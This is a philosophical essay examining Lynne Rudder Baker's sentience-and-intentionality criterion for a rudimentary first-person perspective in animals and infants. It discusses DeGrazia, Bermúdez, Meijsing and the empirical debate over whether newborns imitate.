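# Sentience and intentionality as criteria for a rudimentary first-person perspective in animals

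## What a first-person perspective, sentience and intentionality are

A first-person perspective is the standpoint of a subject on the world or on itself. Adult humans have one, and philosophers of mind disagree about which other animals do. A dog fetching a stick is a useful test case for what such a perspective requires. The dog perceives and acts from where its body is, and most people would say that running feels like something to the dog. Few would say that the dog thinks of itself as the one running.

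Lynne Rudder Baker, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, held that all human infants and many animals, including dogs, have a *rudimentary* first-person perspective. By this she meant a conscious subject's capacity to perceive and act on the world from its own location, without concepts or language. The last versions of her criterion have two conditions, sentience and intentionality. In *Human Persons as Social Entities* (2014), she argued that if the world contained no intentionality, nobody could reasonably explain why a dog keeps fetching the stick that you keep throwing. Both terms have more than one use, and some disagreements about animals are about what the words mean.

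### Sentience

Sentience is the capacity to have felt experiences, such as pain or pleasure. Browning and Birch (2022), in *Animal sentience*, distinguish a broad sense of the word from a narrow one. In the broad sense, an animal is sentient if it has any subjective experience at all, so that there is something it is like to be that animal. In the narrow sense, it is sentient only if some of its experiences feel good or bad. Human pain has both a sensory part, a sensation of injury somewhere in the body, and an unpleasantness that makes it feel bad. A creature that had only sensory experiences, such as seeing colours and hearing sounds, and none that felt good or bad would be sentient in the broad sense but not the narrow one.

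Such a creature may not exist, but the distinction matters because moral philosophers and legislators mostly care about the narrow sense of "sentience", and researchers on fish and invertebrates have therefore concentrated on pain. Baker's condition uses the broad sense. In a short speculation about how the rudimentary perspective evolved, Baker writes "sentience" and puts "consciousness" in brackets after it as a synonym. Since pain is a felt experience, evidence that an animal feels pain is enough to show that it meets her condition, but a failure to find pain does not show that it fails the condition.

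### Intentionality

In philosophy, intentionality is the directedness of mental states, such as beliefs and desires, at something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. A belief about Caesar is directed at Caesar, and so is a hope or a fear about him. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, noticed that the target need not exist. Cleopatra could not have kissed Caesar unless he existed, but people can admire Sherlock Holmes even though he doesn't. Dogs seem to do something similar. If you pretend to throw a stick but keep it in your hand, a dog will often search the grass for a stick that isn't there.

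Intentionality is the property of being about, or directed at, something. The term can mislead readers because "intentional" ordinarily means "on purpose". An intention is one kind of mental state that is about something, the kind that leads to action. Beliefs, hopes and fears are also about things, but they need not involve any purpose. Someone who believes that it is raining has a belief about the weather and may have no plans at all.

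Baker describes the rudimentary perspective as a capacity for intentional behaviour, and says that this capacity requires intentionality. Using both ideas in one definition makes them easier to confuse. Intentional behaviour is behaviour best explained by what the animal believes and wants. For example, a dog runs to the hedge because it wants a stick and believes the stick is there. Both the want and the belief are about the stick, so both have intentionality. A sunflower's turning or a knee-jerk reflex can be explained without beliefs or wants.

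This demands little of the dog, which needs states directed at sticks and hedges but not beliefs about what the thrower believes. Philosophers call having such beliefs higher-order intentionality, and psychologists have spent decades trying to find out whether chimpanzees have it.

Brentano thought that all mental states, and only mental states, have intentionality. If he was right, every felt experience is directed at something, so any sentient creature has intentionality and Baker's second condition adds nothing to her first. But she seems to have meant it to add something. In the same evolutionary speculation, she describes intentionality as "the capacity to direct attention and bodily behavior". On that reading, a creature might feel pain but be unable to do anything about it, and so be sentient without having intentionality. The two conditions are worth stating separately only if intentionality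 means something like this.

### Thinking of oneself as oneself

What the dog is supposed to lack is easiest to see in a story the philosopher John Perry tells about himself in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). He was pushing a cart round a supermarket, following a trail of sugar and trying to find the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each lap round the counter. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper, and he stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart.

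Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was that shopper. This true belief about himself did not stop him. He stopped when he came to believe something he would put in the words "I am making a mess." The "I" is hard to replace. Coming to believe that John Perry was making a mess would explain his stopping only if he also believed that he was John Perry, and he would need "I" to express that belief too. Perry adds a variant with mirrors at the ends of the aisle. He sees a messy shopper in the glass, fails to recognise himself, and correctly believes that the man he sees is making a mess. He would then have walked faster.

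Perry concluded that we must distinguish *what* a person believes from the *state* the person is in when believing it. Anyone can believe of John Perry that he is making a mess, but people who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same sort of state, which leads each of them to look in their own cart.

Baker made much the same point with two sentences about death, "I wonder how I'm going to die" and "I wonder how LB is going to die", where LB is Lynne Baker. She observed that if she had amnesia and didn't know she was Lynne Baker, she could still wonder how she was going to die. She might also read an article about a philosopher called LB and wonder how LB will die, without thinking of her own death. Neither sentence follows from the other, although both are about the same woman.

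On Baker's account, the "I" sentences express a *self-concept*, a way of thinking of oneself as oneself, without a name or description. Baker adds in *Cartesianism and the First-Person Perspective* (2014) that nobody uses a self-concept alone. To promise that I will look after you, I also need the concepts of promising and looking after, which a child acquires by learning a language. She therefore holds that there are no self-concepts without language. People also use self-concepts outside philosophical introspection, for example when someone wishes that she were a movie star.

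Philosophers dispute how special the word "I" is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* entry (2017), Cappelen and Dever argued in 2013 that cases like the shopper's reveal only a general fact about explaining actions by beliefs. Lois Lane's belief that Superman has walked in explains why she smiles, but a belief that Clark Kent has walked in would not, though he is the same man and no "I" is involved. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that there are some essential indexicals, at least in the sense he had in mind in 1979. This dispute bears on Baker's account of human beings much more than on the dog. Perry needed the thought "it's me" because he had first mistaken himself for somebody else, whereas the dog runs from where it stands and never has to work out which animal in the field it is.

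### Two stages, and why Baker needed a criterion

Baker therefore divided the first-person perspective into two stages. At the rudimentary stage, which she ascribed to human infants and to dogs, cows, horses and perhaps all mammals, a subject perceives things and acts on them from its own location, as a baby does when it draws back from a looming figure. This stage is *nonconceptual*, meaning that a creature can be at it without having the concepts needed to describe it. At the *robust* stage, a subject can also conceive of itself as itself, which requires a self-concept and so, for Baker, a language. A baby can see a ball, whereas an adult can also think of herself as seeing one. Baker's older writings can mislead here. In her 2007 paper *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective*, which shares its title with her 2013 book, she used the unqualified phrase "first-person perspective" for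 the robust stage only and ascribed to the dog merely "a perspective" with itself as its origin.

Baker was mainly interested in what a human person is, rather than in dogs. On her constitution view, an organism constitutes each human person without being identical to that person. Her model is a statue and the piece of marble it is made of. The two occupy the same place and form a unity, but the statue is neither the same thing as the marble nor the marble plus some extra ingredient. Similarly, a person and her body differ in what they need to go on existing. The body lasts as long as its organic functions do, while the person lasts as long as she has a first-person perspective.

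On Baker's view, a person begins to exist when a first-person perspective begins. If only the robust stage of that perspective counted, a newborn would not be a person, because it cannot think "I wonder how I'm going to die". Baker therefore holds that a person begins when a human organism can support a *rudimentary* first-person perspective, which she explains in terms of sentience and intentionality.

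The move has an awkward result, because a dog has a rudimentary perspective too and Baker did not think that dogs are persons. She distinguished infants from dogs by what the perspective leads to. A healthy infant cannot ride a bicycle but has the capacity to acquire that ability, which she called a remote capacity. Baker likewise credits the infant, but not the dog, with a remote capacity for the robust stage. She allowed that if dogs did learn to talk and to conceive of themselves in the first person, there would be canine persons. Reviewing her 2013 book, *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective*, the philosopher Owen Flanagan (2015) calls it odd that a person's survival should depend on her perspective while a conscious chimpanzee's does not, since the chimpanzee is also a subject of experience. The objection seems fair, but it applies to her theory of persons. Someone who rejects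 that theory can still ask whether the chimpanzee has a rudimentary perspective and whether Baker was right about what that involves.

### What a criterion has to do

A condition is *necessary* for something if the thing cannot exist without it, and *sufficient* if its presence guarantees the thing. Air is necessary but not sufficient for human life, since people with plenty of air can die of thirst. Swartz (1997), in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, gives the example of a square, which must have four sides, straight sides, sides of equal length, equal angles and a few other properties. Each property is necessary and none is sufficient by itself, but they are *jointly sufficient*, meaning that any figure with all of them is a square.

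Swartz warns that the square is an unusually easy example. He quotes a textbook that listed five conditions, including good batteries and a working tape, as jointly sufficient for hearing music from a Walkman. His students soon found others, such as that the listener must not be deaf and must be wearing the earphones or be close to them. Any list of conditions for a perspective can likewise look complete until somebody describes a creature that meets them all and still seems to have no standpoint of its own.

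The conditions for having a first-person perspective differ from the evidence that an animal has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* entry illustrates this distinction with a locked door. If I opened the door without force, I must have used my key. My opening the door is a reason for thinking that I used the key, but it is not the reason why I used it. Baker called consciousness and intentionality the "ingredients" of the rudimentary perspective, meaning that it consists in them. Fetching a stick is a sign that an animal has these ingredients, but possibly a poor one, since an animal that never fetches may still have a perspective and a robot that fetches well may have none.

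Under the two-condition criterion, a creature has a rudimentary first-person perspective if and only if it is sentient and has intentionality.

- Is each condition necessary? A creature with a perspective that felt nothing, or one whose mental states were directed at nothing, would show that it is not.
- Are the two jointly sufficient? Here the damaging case would be a creature that has both and still lacks a point of view.
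- Which animals meet both? No definition can settle this, and the answer depends on experiments and on how much anyone may infer from them.

In 2000 Baker denied that animals have any first-person perspective. When she first allowed that they could have one, she required a capacity to imitate as well as sentience and intentionality.

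## Up to 2000: animals outside the first-person perspective, and the case for letting them in

In *Persons and Bodies* (2000), Baker held that a being has a first-person perspective if and only if it can think of itself as itself. She had not yet introduced the rudimentary stage, so on her account a dog had a point of view but no first-person perspective. Two philosophers had already argued for a lower threshold. David DeGrazia argued in *Taking Animals Seriously* (1996) that an animal that feels anything is probably an agent and probably self-aware. José Luis Bermúdez argued in *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness* (1998) that nobody could learn to use the word "I" without first having a simpler kind of self-awareness.

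### What Baker granted to animals

Baker divided first-person phenomena into weak and strong ones and attributed the weak ones to animals, since these need only a subject with a standpoint. In *Our Place in Nature*, a later defence of the same theory, she describes nonhuman primates and other higher animals as conscious and as having beliefs, fears and desires. Her example of what an animal might grasp from its standpoint is "danger in that direction". The direction is relative to where the animal stands, and the animal can get it right without thinking about itself.

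The strong phenomena involve a second layer. Someone who says "I am registered to vote" refers to herself in the first person. Baker explained in 2007 that if she says "I believe that I am registered to vote", she also attributes that first-person reference to herself. Baker marked the inner "I" with an asterisk, a notation that the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda had introduced for the word "he". In "John believes that he is bald", "he" may refer to John or to another man, and the asterisk shows that John is thinking of himself as himself.

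Meijsing (2006), in *The Development of the First-Person Perspective*, points out that "I" never has this ambiguity, so the asterisk is unnecessary there. According to Meijsing, Baker wanted to stress the capacity for thoughts about one's own thoughts. Meijsing agrees that this capacity may be crucial to the difference between most humans and other animals, but she holds that it presupposes a first-person perspective and so cannot be what constitutes one. This seems right if "first-person perspective" means a standpoint, since a creature must already have a standpoint to think about its own thoughts.

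Part of the disagreement is over terminology. In *Persons, Social Agency, and Constitution*, Wilson agrees with much of Baker's book, but he uses "first-person perspective" to mean merely a subjective point of view and coins "strong first-person perspective" for what she thought only persons have.

Baker had reasons for reserving the phrase "first-person perspective" for self-conscious beings. In *The first-person perspective*, Baker (1998) complained that philosophers of cognitive science badly underrated self-consciousness, treating felt experience as the real difficulty and assuming that self-consciousness would be easy once they understood experience. In *The First-Person Perspective*, the third chapter of her book, Baker (2000) argued that an inner life depends on self-consciousness, and concluded that she was closer in kind to a self-conscious Martian than to a racehorse. In the sixth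 chapter, *The Importance of Being a Person*, she allowed that animals can try to survive and reproduce, but denied that they can have any conception of their own futures. She inferred that they cannot matter to themselves in the way that persons do.

In her later defence, Baker argued from this contrast. She held that biologists find no gap between human animals and the other higher primates, but that self-consciousness is unique to human persons and is not an extension of any other property. If it were merely another property of human animals, it would open such a gap. She concluded that self-consciousness marks the arrival of a new kind of thing, a person constituted by a human animal.

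The argument works only if other animals have no self-consciousness. Baker thought that plain consciousness comes in degrees and perhaps begins with creatures as simple as earthworms. If self-consciousness also came in degrees, it would no longer be unique in the sense she needed. The inference is also doubtful in itself. Elephants differ strikingly from their nearest living relatives in having trunks, but nobody concludes that an elephant's body constitutes some further thing. Baker tried to block such comparisons with the example of wings. She said that flying is found in many species and lies on a continuum with swimming and running, whereas nothing lies on a continuum with deciding to change one's life. But she and DeGrazia disagree about exactly that last claim.

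Baker was unpersuaded by experiments meant to show self-consciousness in animals. She allowed that chimpanzees that recognise themselves in mirrors might stand somewhere between dogs and persons. She said she would find such studies more satisfying if researchers found the evidence in the wild, and if chimpanzees passed the behaviour on to their offspring. It is hard to see why passing it on matters, since an animal might conceive of itself without teaching its young anything.

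In 2000, Baker already held that dogs have both sentience and intentionality, but she did not think that these amounted to a first-person perspective. When she later said that they did, she had changed what she counted as a first-person perspective much more than her view of dogs.

### DeGrazia's chain from feeling to self-awareness

DeGrazia attributes a good deal more to animals, and he distinguishes three kinds of self-awareness. Introspective self-awareness is awareness of one's own feelings, desires and beliefs. Social self-awareness is awareness of one's position in a group, as when a monkey keeps track of its changing rank. Bodily self-awareness is awareness of one's own body as different from everything else, because one feels things in it and controls it directly. He takes the bodily kind to be the most basic. An animal can deliberately navigate a group only if it is aware of its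 own actions, so a monkey with a sense of rank must also have a sense of its body.

His main argument starts lower down, with feeling. Kaiser, in *Taking Bodily Self-Awareness in Animals Seriously*, assembles it from DeGrazia's 1996 book and a 2009 chapter, "Self-Awareness in Animals":

1. A conscious animal is sentient.
2. A sentient animal can have pleasant and unpleasant feelings.
3. An animal with such feelings has desires.
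4. An animal with desires also has beliefs.
5. An animal whose feelings, desires and beliefs work together has a disposition to "go for" things.
6. An animal with that disposition is an agent and can act intentionally.
7. An agent is aware of itself as lasting through time.
8. An animal that is aware of itself in this way is self-aware.

It follows that every conscious animal is self-aware. DeGrazia reached this conclusion in 1996 with a shorter argument. He argued independently that conscious animals are agents, then borrowed the premise that agency implies self-consciousness from the philosopher Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). In 2009 DeGrazia filled in the reasoning behind that premise by appealing to awareness of time.

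Kaiser calls the opening steps uncontroversial, but they depend on what "sentience" means. If "conscious" covers a creature that is sentient only in Browning and Birch's broad sense, consciousness does not imply pleasant or unpleasant feelings. DeGrazia replies by asking what sentience would be for if an animal could not act to get away from painful things and towards pleasant ones. This is a sensible reason to doubt that such creatures ever evolved, but it does not show that they are impossible.

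The step from feelings to desires is the safest in the chain, since it is hard to make sense of an unpleasant feeling that an animal has no desire to stop. The step from desires to beliefs is less certain, because a hungry newborn wants something and cries but may have no belief about what would help, or even that anything would. DeGrazia includes beliefs because a desire without any view of the surroundings does not lead to one action rather than another. This reasoning is fair for an animal that looks for food but weaker for one that only cries or writhes.

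Critics have mostly attacked the fifth step. Kaiser refers to the philosopher Gary Steiner among those who doubt that feelings, beliefs and agency are as closely connected as DeGrazia supposes. Someone could also object to the sixth step using an older argument of Baker's. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Baker's Argument*, she reasoned that an agent must be able to form intentions, that forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective, and that machines are not agents because they lack this perspective. If dogs also lack it, the same reasoning would imply that they form no intentions and are not agents.

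Regan and Baker, in her earlier work, thus held roughly the same principle, that only a creature with some first-person standpoint on itself can be an agent. DeGrazia argues that dogs have self-awareness because they obviously act, while a defender of Baker's older view could argue that dogs do not really act because they lack a first-person perspective. DeGrazia's argument is stronger, because it is much more certain that a dog acts, in the ordinary sense of going after what it wants, than that any theory of what acting requires is correct. Baker later moved partway toward his view by defining the rudimentary stage of the first-person perspective as a capacity for intentional behaviour.

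### The Labrador at the doorknob

The argument depends mostly on its seventh step, that an agent is aware of itself as lasting through time. DeGrazia's best example is his family's Labrador retriever, who reared up on her back legs and tried to turn the doorknob, apparently frustrated at being shut in the study. DeGrazia argues that wanting and intending to do something amount to a rudimentary plan, which includes a representation of the finished action. He concludes that the dog must have some sense of herself as being around long enough to finish, even if something stops her, as the doorknob presumably did.

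The dog has to continue to exist long enough to get through the door, but does she also have to be *aware* that she will? Her legs have to keep working too, and it would be strange to say that she represents this. She seems to need to represent an open door, or the hall beyond it. She can leave herself out of that representation for the same reason that she can leave herself out of "danger in that direction".

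DeGrazia would object that the dog wants to be out, not merely for the door to be open. The dog would be no happier if it opened and somebody held her back by the collar. That is true, but it shows only that her desire concerns her, not that it presents her to herself. A thirsty animal wants water in its own mouth, but it is not obvious that the animal has to single out that mouth in thought, because no other mouth is a candidate. The example establishes that the dog looks ahead, but it remains open whether looking ahead brings with it even a dim awareness of oneself.

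The eighth step depends on what "self-aware" means, and Kaiser observes that DeGrazia never defines the term. This allows what Kaiser calls the Consciousness Challenge, which he associates with Baker. Someone can accept every fact DeGrazia reports about animals but hold that these facts show only consciousness, not self-awareness. The Labrador would fit quite well among Baker's weak first-person phenomena.

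DeGrazia says that bodily self-awareness is why "one does not eat oneself", but this is weak support for his case because Meijsing explains the same fact without any awareness. A living system continually rebuilds itself and maintains its own boundary, so a hungry organism does not normally eat itself, since that would destroy the organisation that keeps it alive. She adds that such a system need not be conscious. Even an amoeba does not normally eat itself, so the same behaviour in a dog is little evidence that the dog is self-aware.

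DeGrazia wrote in 1996 that "consciousness does not logically entail self-awareness", and claimed only that evolution, behaviour and physiology make it probable that actual conscious animals are self-aware. In 2009 he ascribed bodily self-awareness to "most or all" sentient animals. This cautious wording suits the argument better than a string of "musts", but the conclusion becomes less certain with each added step that is only probable. If, for illustration, each of the eight steps had a 90 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all eight hold would be about 43 per cent. The early steps are more likely to hold than the whole chain, and Baker's criterion depends only on them.

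This is because intentionality comes in at the third and fourth steps. If DeGrazia is right, an animal that can feel good or bad already meets the second condition, so sentience alone would be enough. The possibility of a creature that feels pain but can do nothing about it gave Baker a reason to state the conditions separately, and DeGrazia's evolutionary question is meant to rule out such a creature.

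Because DeGrazia claims only that sentient animals probably also have intentionality, the two conditions remain distinct even if the same animals meet both. Philosophers often illustrate this point with hearts and kidneys, since having a heart is different from having kidneys even if every animal with a heart also has kidneys. On DeGrazia's view, one could look for sentience alone to find out *which* animals have a rudimentary perspective, but an account of what the perspective consists in would still need to mention both conditions.

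### Bermúdez on learning to say "I"

Bermúdez argued against views on which thinking of oneself depends on language. In Kaiser's summary of the reasoning behind these views, a self-aware creature must have "I"-thoughts, which require a concept of oneself, which in turn requires the linguistic ability to refer to oneself as oneself. On this reasoning, animals are not self-aware because they lack that ability. Baker's position in 2000 is a version of this argument, with "first-person perspective" in place of "self-aware".

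Some critics attack the link between concepts and language. The philosopher Colin Allen, for example, credits an animal with a concept if it can systematically tell things of one sort from things of other sorts, even if it has no word for them. Bermúdez goes further and argues that the views under attack are circular in two ways.

The first circle arises if we try to explain what is special about "I"-thoughts by saying that they are the thoughts of someone who has mastered the word "I". We then have to say what mastering the word involves. "I" refers to whoever produces it, so it picks out the mother when she speaks and the child when he speaks. To use it with understanding, the child has to grasp that *he himself* is speaking. But that is an "I"-thought, which is what we set out to explain.

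The second circle, which concerns learning, is more damaging. If a child needs the word "I" before he can have first-person thoughts, and needs those thoughts before he can master the word, he can never acquire either. But children do learn the word, so Bermúdez concluded that they must begin with first-person thoughts of a simpler, nonconceptual kind. Infants, he wrote, "are born into the first-person perspective". He accepted that this extends the perspective beyond humans and even beyond the higher mammals.

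A defender of Baker's view might reply that children acquire the word and the thought together, just as they learn buying and selling together, without paradox. This reply breaks the second circle, since it denies that either ability has to come first, but it leaves the child's achievement with nothing to develop from. Meijsing objects that Baker, in *Persons and Bodies*, treats the first-person perspective as entirely of its own kind and not derived from any nonlinguistic capacity, and so does not explain how a child comes to have it. Buying and selling develop from simpler things that children already do, such as handing over toys and grabbing them back, and it would be surprising if thinking of oneself had no such beginnings.

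Bermúdez's best candidate for the simpler thing is proprioception, the sense of the position and movement of one's own body. With your eyes shut, you can tell whether your legs are crossed without having to work out whose legs they are. Philosophers call such knowledge *immune to error through misidentification*. You may be wrong that your legs are crossed, but you cannot be right that someone's legs are crossed and wrong about whose they are.

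People can see themselves in a mirror without realizing who it is. Kaiser recounts that the physicist Ernst Mach once got on a bus in Vienna, saw a man in the mirror whom he took for a shabby pedagogue, and then discovered that the man was himself. Nobody makes this mistake through proprioception. Bermúdez infers that proprioception gives a creature a way, perhaps the most primitive one, to register the difference between itself and everything else without words or concepts.

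Baker thought that every use of "I" is immune to this sort of error, because a speaker who says "I" is never mistaken about which person she means. Meijsing answers that this confuses a fact about a word with a fact about knowledge. Mach's error about the pedagogue came from how he got his information. Gareth Evans had shown in 1982 that we learn many facts about our bodies, such as being hot and sticky or being pushed, in a way that means the question "but is it me?" cannot arise. Dogs also have proprioception, and they have no more need to ask that question than we do.

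It is less clear that this amounts to awareness of a *self*. Proprioception may be immune to mistakes about whose body it concerns because it never has to specify whose body that is. Similarly, a thermometer on a kitchen wall cannot register the temperature of the wrong kitchen, because it responds to only one, but nobody would infer that it represents that kitchen as its own. Kaiser mentions that Kristina Musholt has criticised the claim that proprioceptive awareness is genuine self-awareness. Some phenomenologists also object to Bermúdez. They accept that proprioception is a form of self-awareness but reject his description of it as the perception of a bounded physical object.

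Bermúdez's argument from learning is therefore more secure than his account of what comes before the word "I". He gives a good reason to believe that something first-personal precedes the word, but this leaves open whether it is a sense of self or only a standpoint of the kind Baker allowed dogs. The argument is also about creatures that later learn the word. It extends to dogs only because they share the most likely starting points, such as proprioception.

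Bermúdez describes a kind of state that can satisfy both conditions at once, rather than deriving intentionality from sentience as DeGrazia does. Feeling that one's legs are crossed is an experience, and it is also about one's legs. Because it is directed at something without being a belief or a desire, it helps with the worry about the crying newborn. However, proprioception bears on sentience only when it is felt, and Meijsing notes that it mostly runs automatically and that people hardly ever notice the adjustments that keep them upright.

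Meijsing takes the gradual approach further than either man. She connects the perspective above all with movement, and cites an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They reared kittens in the dark except for several hours a day, when some explored actively and others saw their surroundings only while being moved through them. After some weeks the active kittens had normal visual and motor skills, and the passive ones had serious impairments. Learning to see from a place seems to depend on acting from it, which fits Baker's later idea that directing one's behaviour is part of having a perspective.

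But Meijsing also holds that any living organism has a point of view "in some way", even without consciousness or intentionality. If so, neither of Baker's conditions would be necessary. This stretches the idea of a point of view too far to be useful. A bacterium has a boundary, and things can be good or bad for it, but that gives it interests, not the kind of standpoint that sentience and intentionality are meant to capture.

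### The infant problem

Baker's 2000 view had a difficulty with newborn babies that was separate from the question of dogs. It counted them as persons but had no rudimentary stage of the first-person perspective to put them in, so she required only the *capacity* for that perspective. She wrote that a thing has this capacity at a given time if it then has all the structural properties that the perspective requires, and either has already shown such a perspective or is in an environment that favours developing one.

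The first alternative in Baker's definition covers people who are asleep or under anaesthetic. Meijsing describes her own three hours under a general anaesthetic, when she had no experiences at all. By Baker's definition she was still a person, because she had shown a first-person perspective before and her brain could still support one. The second alternative covers babies, who have not yet shown a first-person perspective but are surrounded by people who will talk to them.

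The difficulty lies in the structural properties, which Baker left to neurophysiologists to determine. A newborn's nervous system still has much developing to do, and very probably cannot yet support the thought "I wonder how I'm going to die". If the definition requires all the properties to be present now, the newborn fails it. If the properties may still be developing, then, as Meijsing argues, a foetus passes as well, because its properties also need only some development and the uterus is for the time being the most favourable environment it could have. Baker could not accept this, since she denied that she had ever been a foetus. The chapter in which she distinguished herself from a racehorse also distinguished her from an early-term foetus.

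Dating the first-person perspective from when the child can think of itself as itself creates a different problem. Kazez (2012), in *Taking Persons too Seriously*, imagines a baby that has no first-person perspective at one instant and has one at the next, presumably because of some new activity in its brain. On Baker's theory, the baby's body now constitutes a new entity, a person. Kazez asks why the new brain activity should not simply give the baby the new property of being a person.

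Meijsing also complains that the organism struggles to the brink of personhood, and then "someone else will take all the credit". The organism has spent months learning to reach, to balance and to find its way about, but none of this would be part of the person's own history, because the person did not yet exist.

Baker could avoid both problems if a person came into existence with something that babies already have at or near birth. The weak first-person phenomena were the obvious candidate, since an infant feels things and acts on them from its own location. But in 2000 she had said that animals have these phenomena without having a first-person perspective. If the phenomena were enough to give an infant a first-person perspective, they would be enough to give a dog one too.

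## 2005 to 2012: three conditions, with imitation as the third

Baker (2005), in *When Does a Person Begin?*, proposed a solution to the infant problem. She argued that an organism and the person it constitutes may begin to exist at different times, and that biology cannot determine when the person begins, because "Ontology is not a branch of biology." She therefore needed a feature of babies other than being alive and human to mark the beginning of a person, and she chose a first-person perspective at an early, rudimentary stage. Baker later traced the distinction between the rudimentary and robust stages to this paper.

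With the new stage, she no longer had to base a newborn's personhood on a mere capacity for a first-person perspective, which a foetus might share. She could credit the newborn with a simple form of the perspective itself, even if its brain could not yet support a thought like "I wonder how I'm going to die". She could also exclude an early foetus, which does not yet feel or want anything. Her claim about newborns therefore depended heavily on the conditions for reaching the rudimentary stage.

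In *Our Place in Nature*, Baker writes that the rudimentary perspective "is defined by sentience, intentionality and a capacity to imitate". She gives the same three conditions in *What does it mean to be one of us?* (2008), a commentary on an article by the philosopher Jan Bransen, and adds that humans share this rudimentary stage with higher animals such as dogs, cats and nonhuman primates.

She worded the conditions more consistently than she applied them. In one footnote of *Our Place in Nature* she describes dogs as having intentional states but no first-person perspectives, and in the next she ascribes rudimentary first-person perspectives to nonhuman primates and human infants. Since she had long held that dogs feel things and have beliefs and desires, only the imitation condition could have excluded them. She may have intended this, or the earlier footnote may have kept her older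 use of "first-person perspective". By 2008 she ascribed rudimentary first-person perspectives to dogs and cats.

Baker also left imitation out of her 2008 account of when a person begins. She wrote that persons do not come into existence "until human fetuses are developed enough to be sentient and to have intentionality". If those two conditions are enough, a person might begin some time before birth. Requiring imitation as well would probably make the beginning later, and how much later depends on when babies can first imitate.

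### Baker's reason for the third condition

Baker defended the imitation condition in *From Consciousness to Self-Consciousness* (2012). She thought a first-person perspective "is more than mere sentience and intentionality", and that all the animals to which she would intuitively ascribe one "are to some degree imitative". Kaiser, who quotes the passage, says Baker adds the condition "somewhat arbitrarily".

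He has a point, since dogs, cats and primates also all have backbones, and Baker would not have made a backbone a fourth condition. If every creature with a first-person perspective imitates, imitation may be a useful sign of one, or it may just be common among animals that live in groups. To show that imitation is part of what the perspective consists in, Baker needed an example of a creature that feels, believes and wants but has no standpoint because it cannot imitate. Such a creature is hard to think of, since even a dog that never copied anybody would see a stick from where it stood and run to it from there.

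The imitation condition also fits badly with Baker's account of what a perspective is. In the same 2012 paper, she explains that to have a perspective is to perceive the world from a particular place and time, and that the rudimentary kind makes no explicit reference to a subject. The subject is only where the perceiving happens. This explanation involves no other creatures, but imitation requires another creature to imitate.

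In 2012 Baker identified "mere consciousness" with the rudimentary first-person perspective, so imitation became a condition of consciousness too. An animal that felt pain and wanted it to stop, but could not imitate, would then be sentient without being conscious. Two years later she used "sentience" and "consciousness" as synonyms. Readers who assume the later usage will find the 2012 claim much stranger than she intended.

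There is a better argument for the imitation condition than the one Baker gave. A baby cannot see its own tongue, so to copy someone sticking out theirs, it has to connect the look of another face with the feel of its own. Psychologists call matching one's own movements to someone else's the correspondence problem. A creature that solved it would seem to register its own body as the counterpart of another body, and that sounds like the beginning of a standpoint on oneself. *Newborn Imitation* (Leys 2020) includes theories of the self among those that psychologists and philosophers would have to modify or abandon if babies cannot imitate at birth.

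This argument may make imitation relevant to the wrong stage, because Baker's rudimentary stage was supposed to involve only a place from which to perceive and act, with no grasp of oneself. The argument also depends on newborns being able to solve the correspondence problem, which psychologists have debated for nearly half a century.

### Do newborns imitate?

Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported in 1977 that babies in their first weeks copied adults' facial and hand gestures. Their first experiment included six infants. Babies often stick out their tongues unprompted, so researchers count it as imitation when a baby does it more often after seeing a tongue than after seeing something else, typically an open mouth.

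The report contradicted the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who had placed the beginnings of imitation several months later. Five years afterwards, Tiffany Field and colleagues reported that babies copied facial expressions in their first few days. *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, by Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, recounts that psychologists generally concluded that humans are born with a solution to the correspondence problem. So in 2005 Baker could reasonably have expected newborns to pass a test of imitation.

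There were already doubts about neonatal imitation. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation*, a critical review, reports a count by the psychologist Moshe Anisfeld in which 63 per cent of the conditions tested showed no effect. Tongue protrusion did best, but 48 per cent of the experiments on it failed. It is also a poor gesture to rely on, because newborns respond to many things with their mouths. According to *Testing the arousal hypothesis of neonatal imitation in infant rhesus macaques*, they change how they suck when given something sweet and make mouthing movements at the smell of their mother's milk. If an excited baby sticks out its tongue at anything interesting, and a moving tongue is more interesting than an open mouth, the baby will appear to imitate when it is only aroused.

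Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, set out to measure the effect properly. They recruited 106 infants in Australia and tested them at about one, three, six and nine weeks of age. Each time, an infant saw eleven displays for a minute apiece:

- four faces (tongue out, mouth open, happy, sad);
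- two hand movements (a pointing finger and a grasp);
- three sounds ("mmm", "eee" and a click);
- two objects that moved rather like faces, namely a spoon poking through a tube and a box opening.

The experimenter performed the action for fifteen seconds, waited for fifteen, and repeated the sequence. Two scorers counted the infants' gestures from video, and one of them did not know the purpose of the study. The team excluded babies who slept or cried through a session, which left 64 infants for the longitudinal analysis.

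The eleven displays made this study more demanding than earlier ones, because each gesture had one matching display and ten others for comparison. If babies imitate tongue protrusion, they should stick out their tongues more after seeing that display than after seeing any of the other ten.

The infants did not imitate sticking out the tongue. They stuck out their tongues more often in response to a tongue than to the objects, hands or sounds, but no more often than to an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face. They showed no imitation of the other eight gestures either. Only about half of the babies stuck out their tongues at all when they saw a tongue, and those that did so at one age were not reliably more likely to do so at another.

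Oostenbroek and colleagues could also reproduce the classic result. When they used only the open mouth for comparison and looked at one age at a time, babies appeared to imitate tongue protrusion at one week and at nine weeks. When they used the happy face instead, the effect disappeared at every age. They tested nine gestures at four ages, and in 14 of the 36 cases babies made a gesture more often in response to that gesture than to at least one of the comparison displays. In no case did they make it more often than in response to every comparison display. An experimenter who happened to choose a favourable comparison would therefore have reported imitation in good faith.

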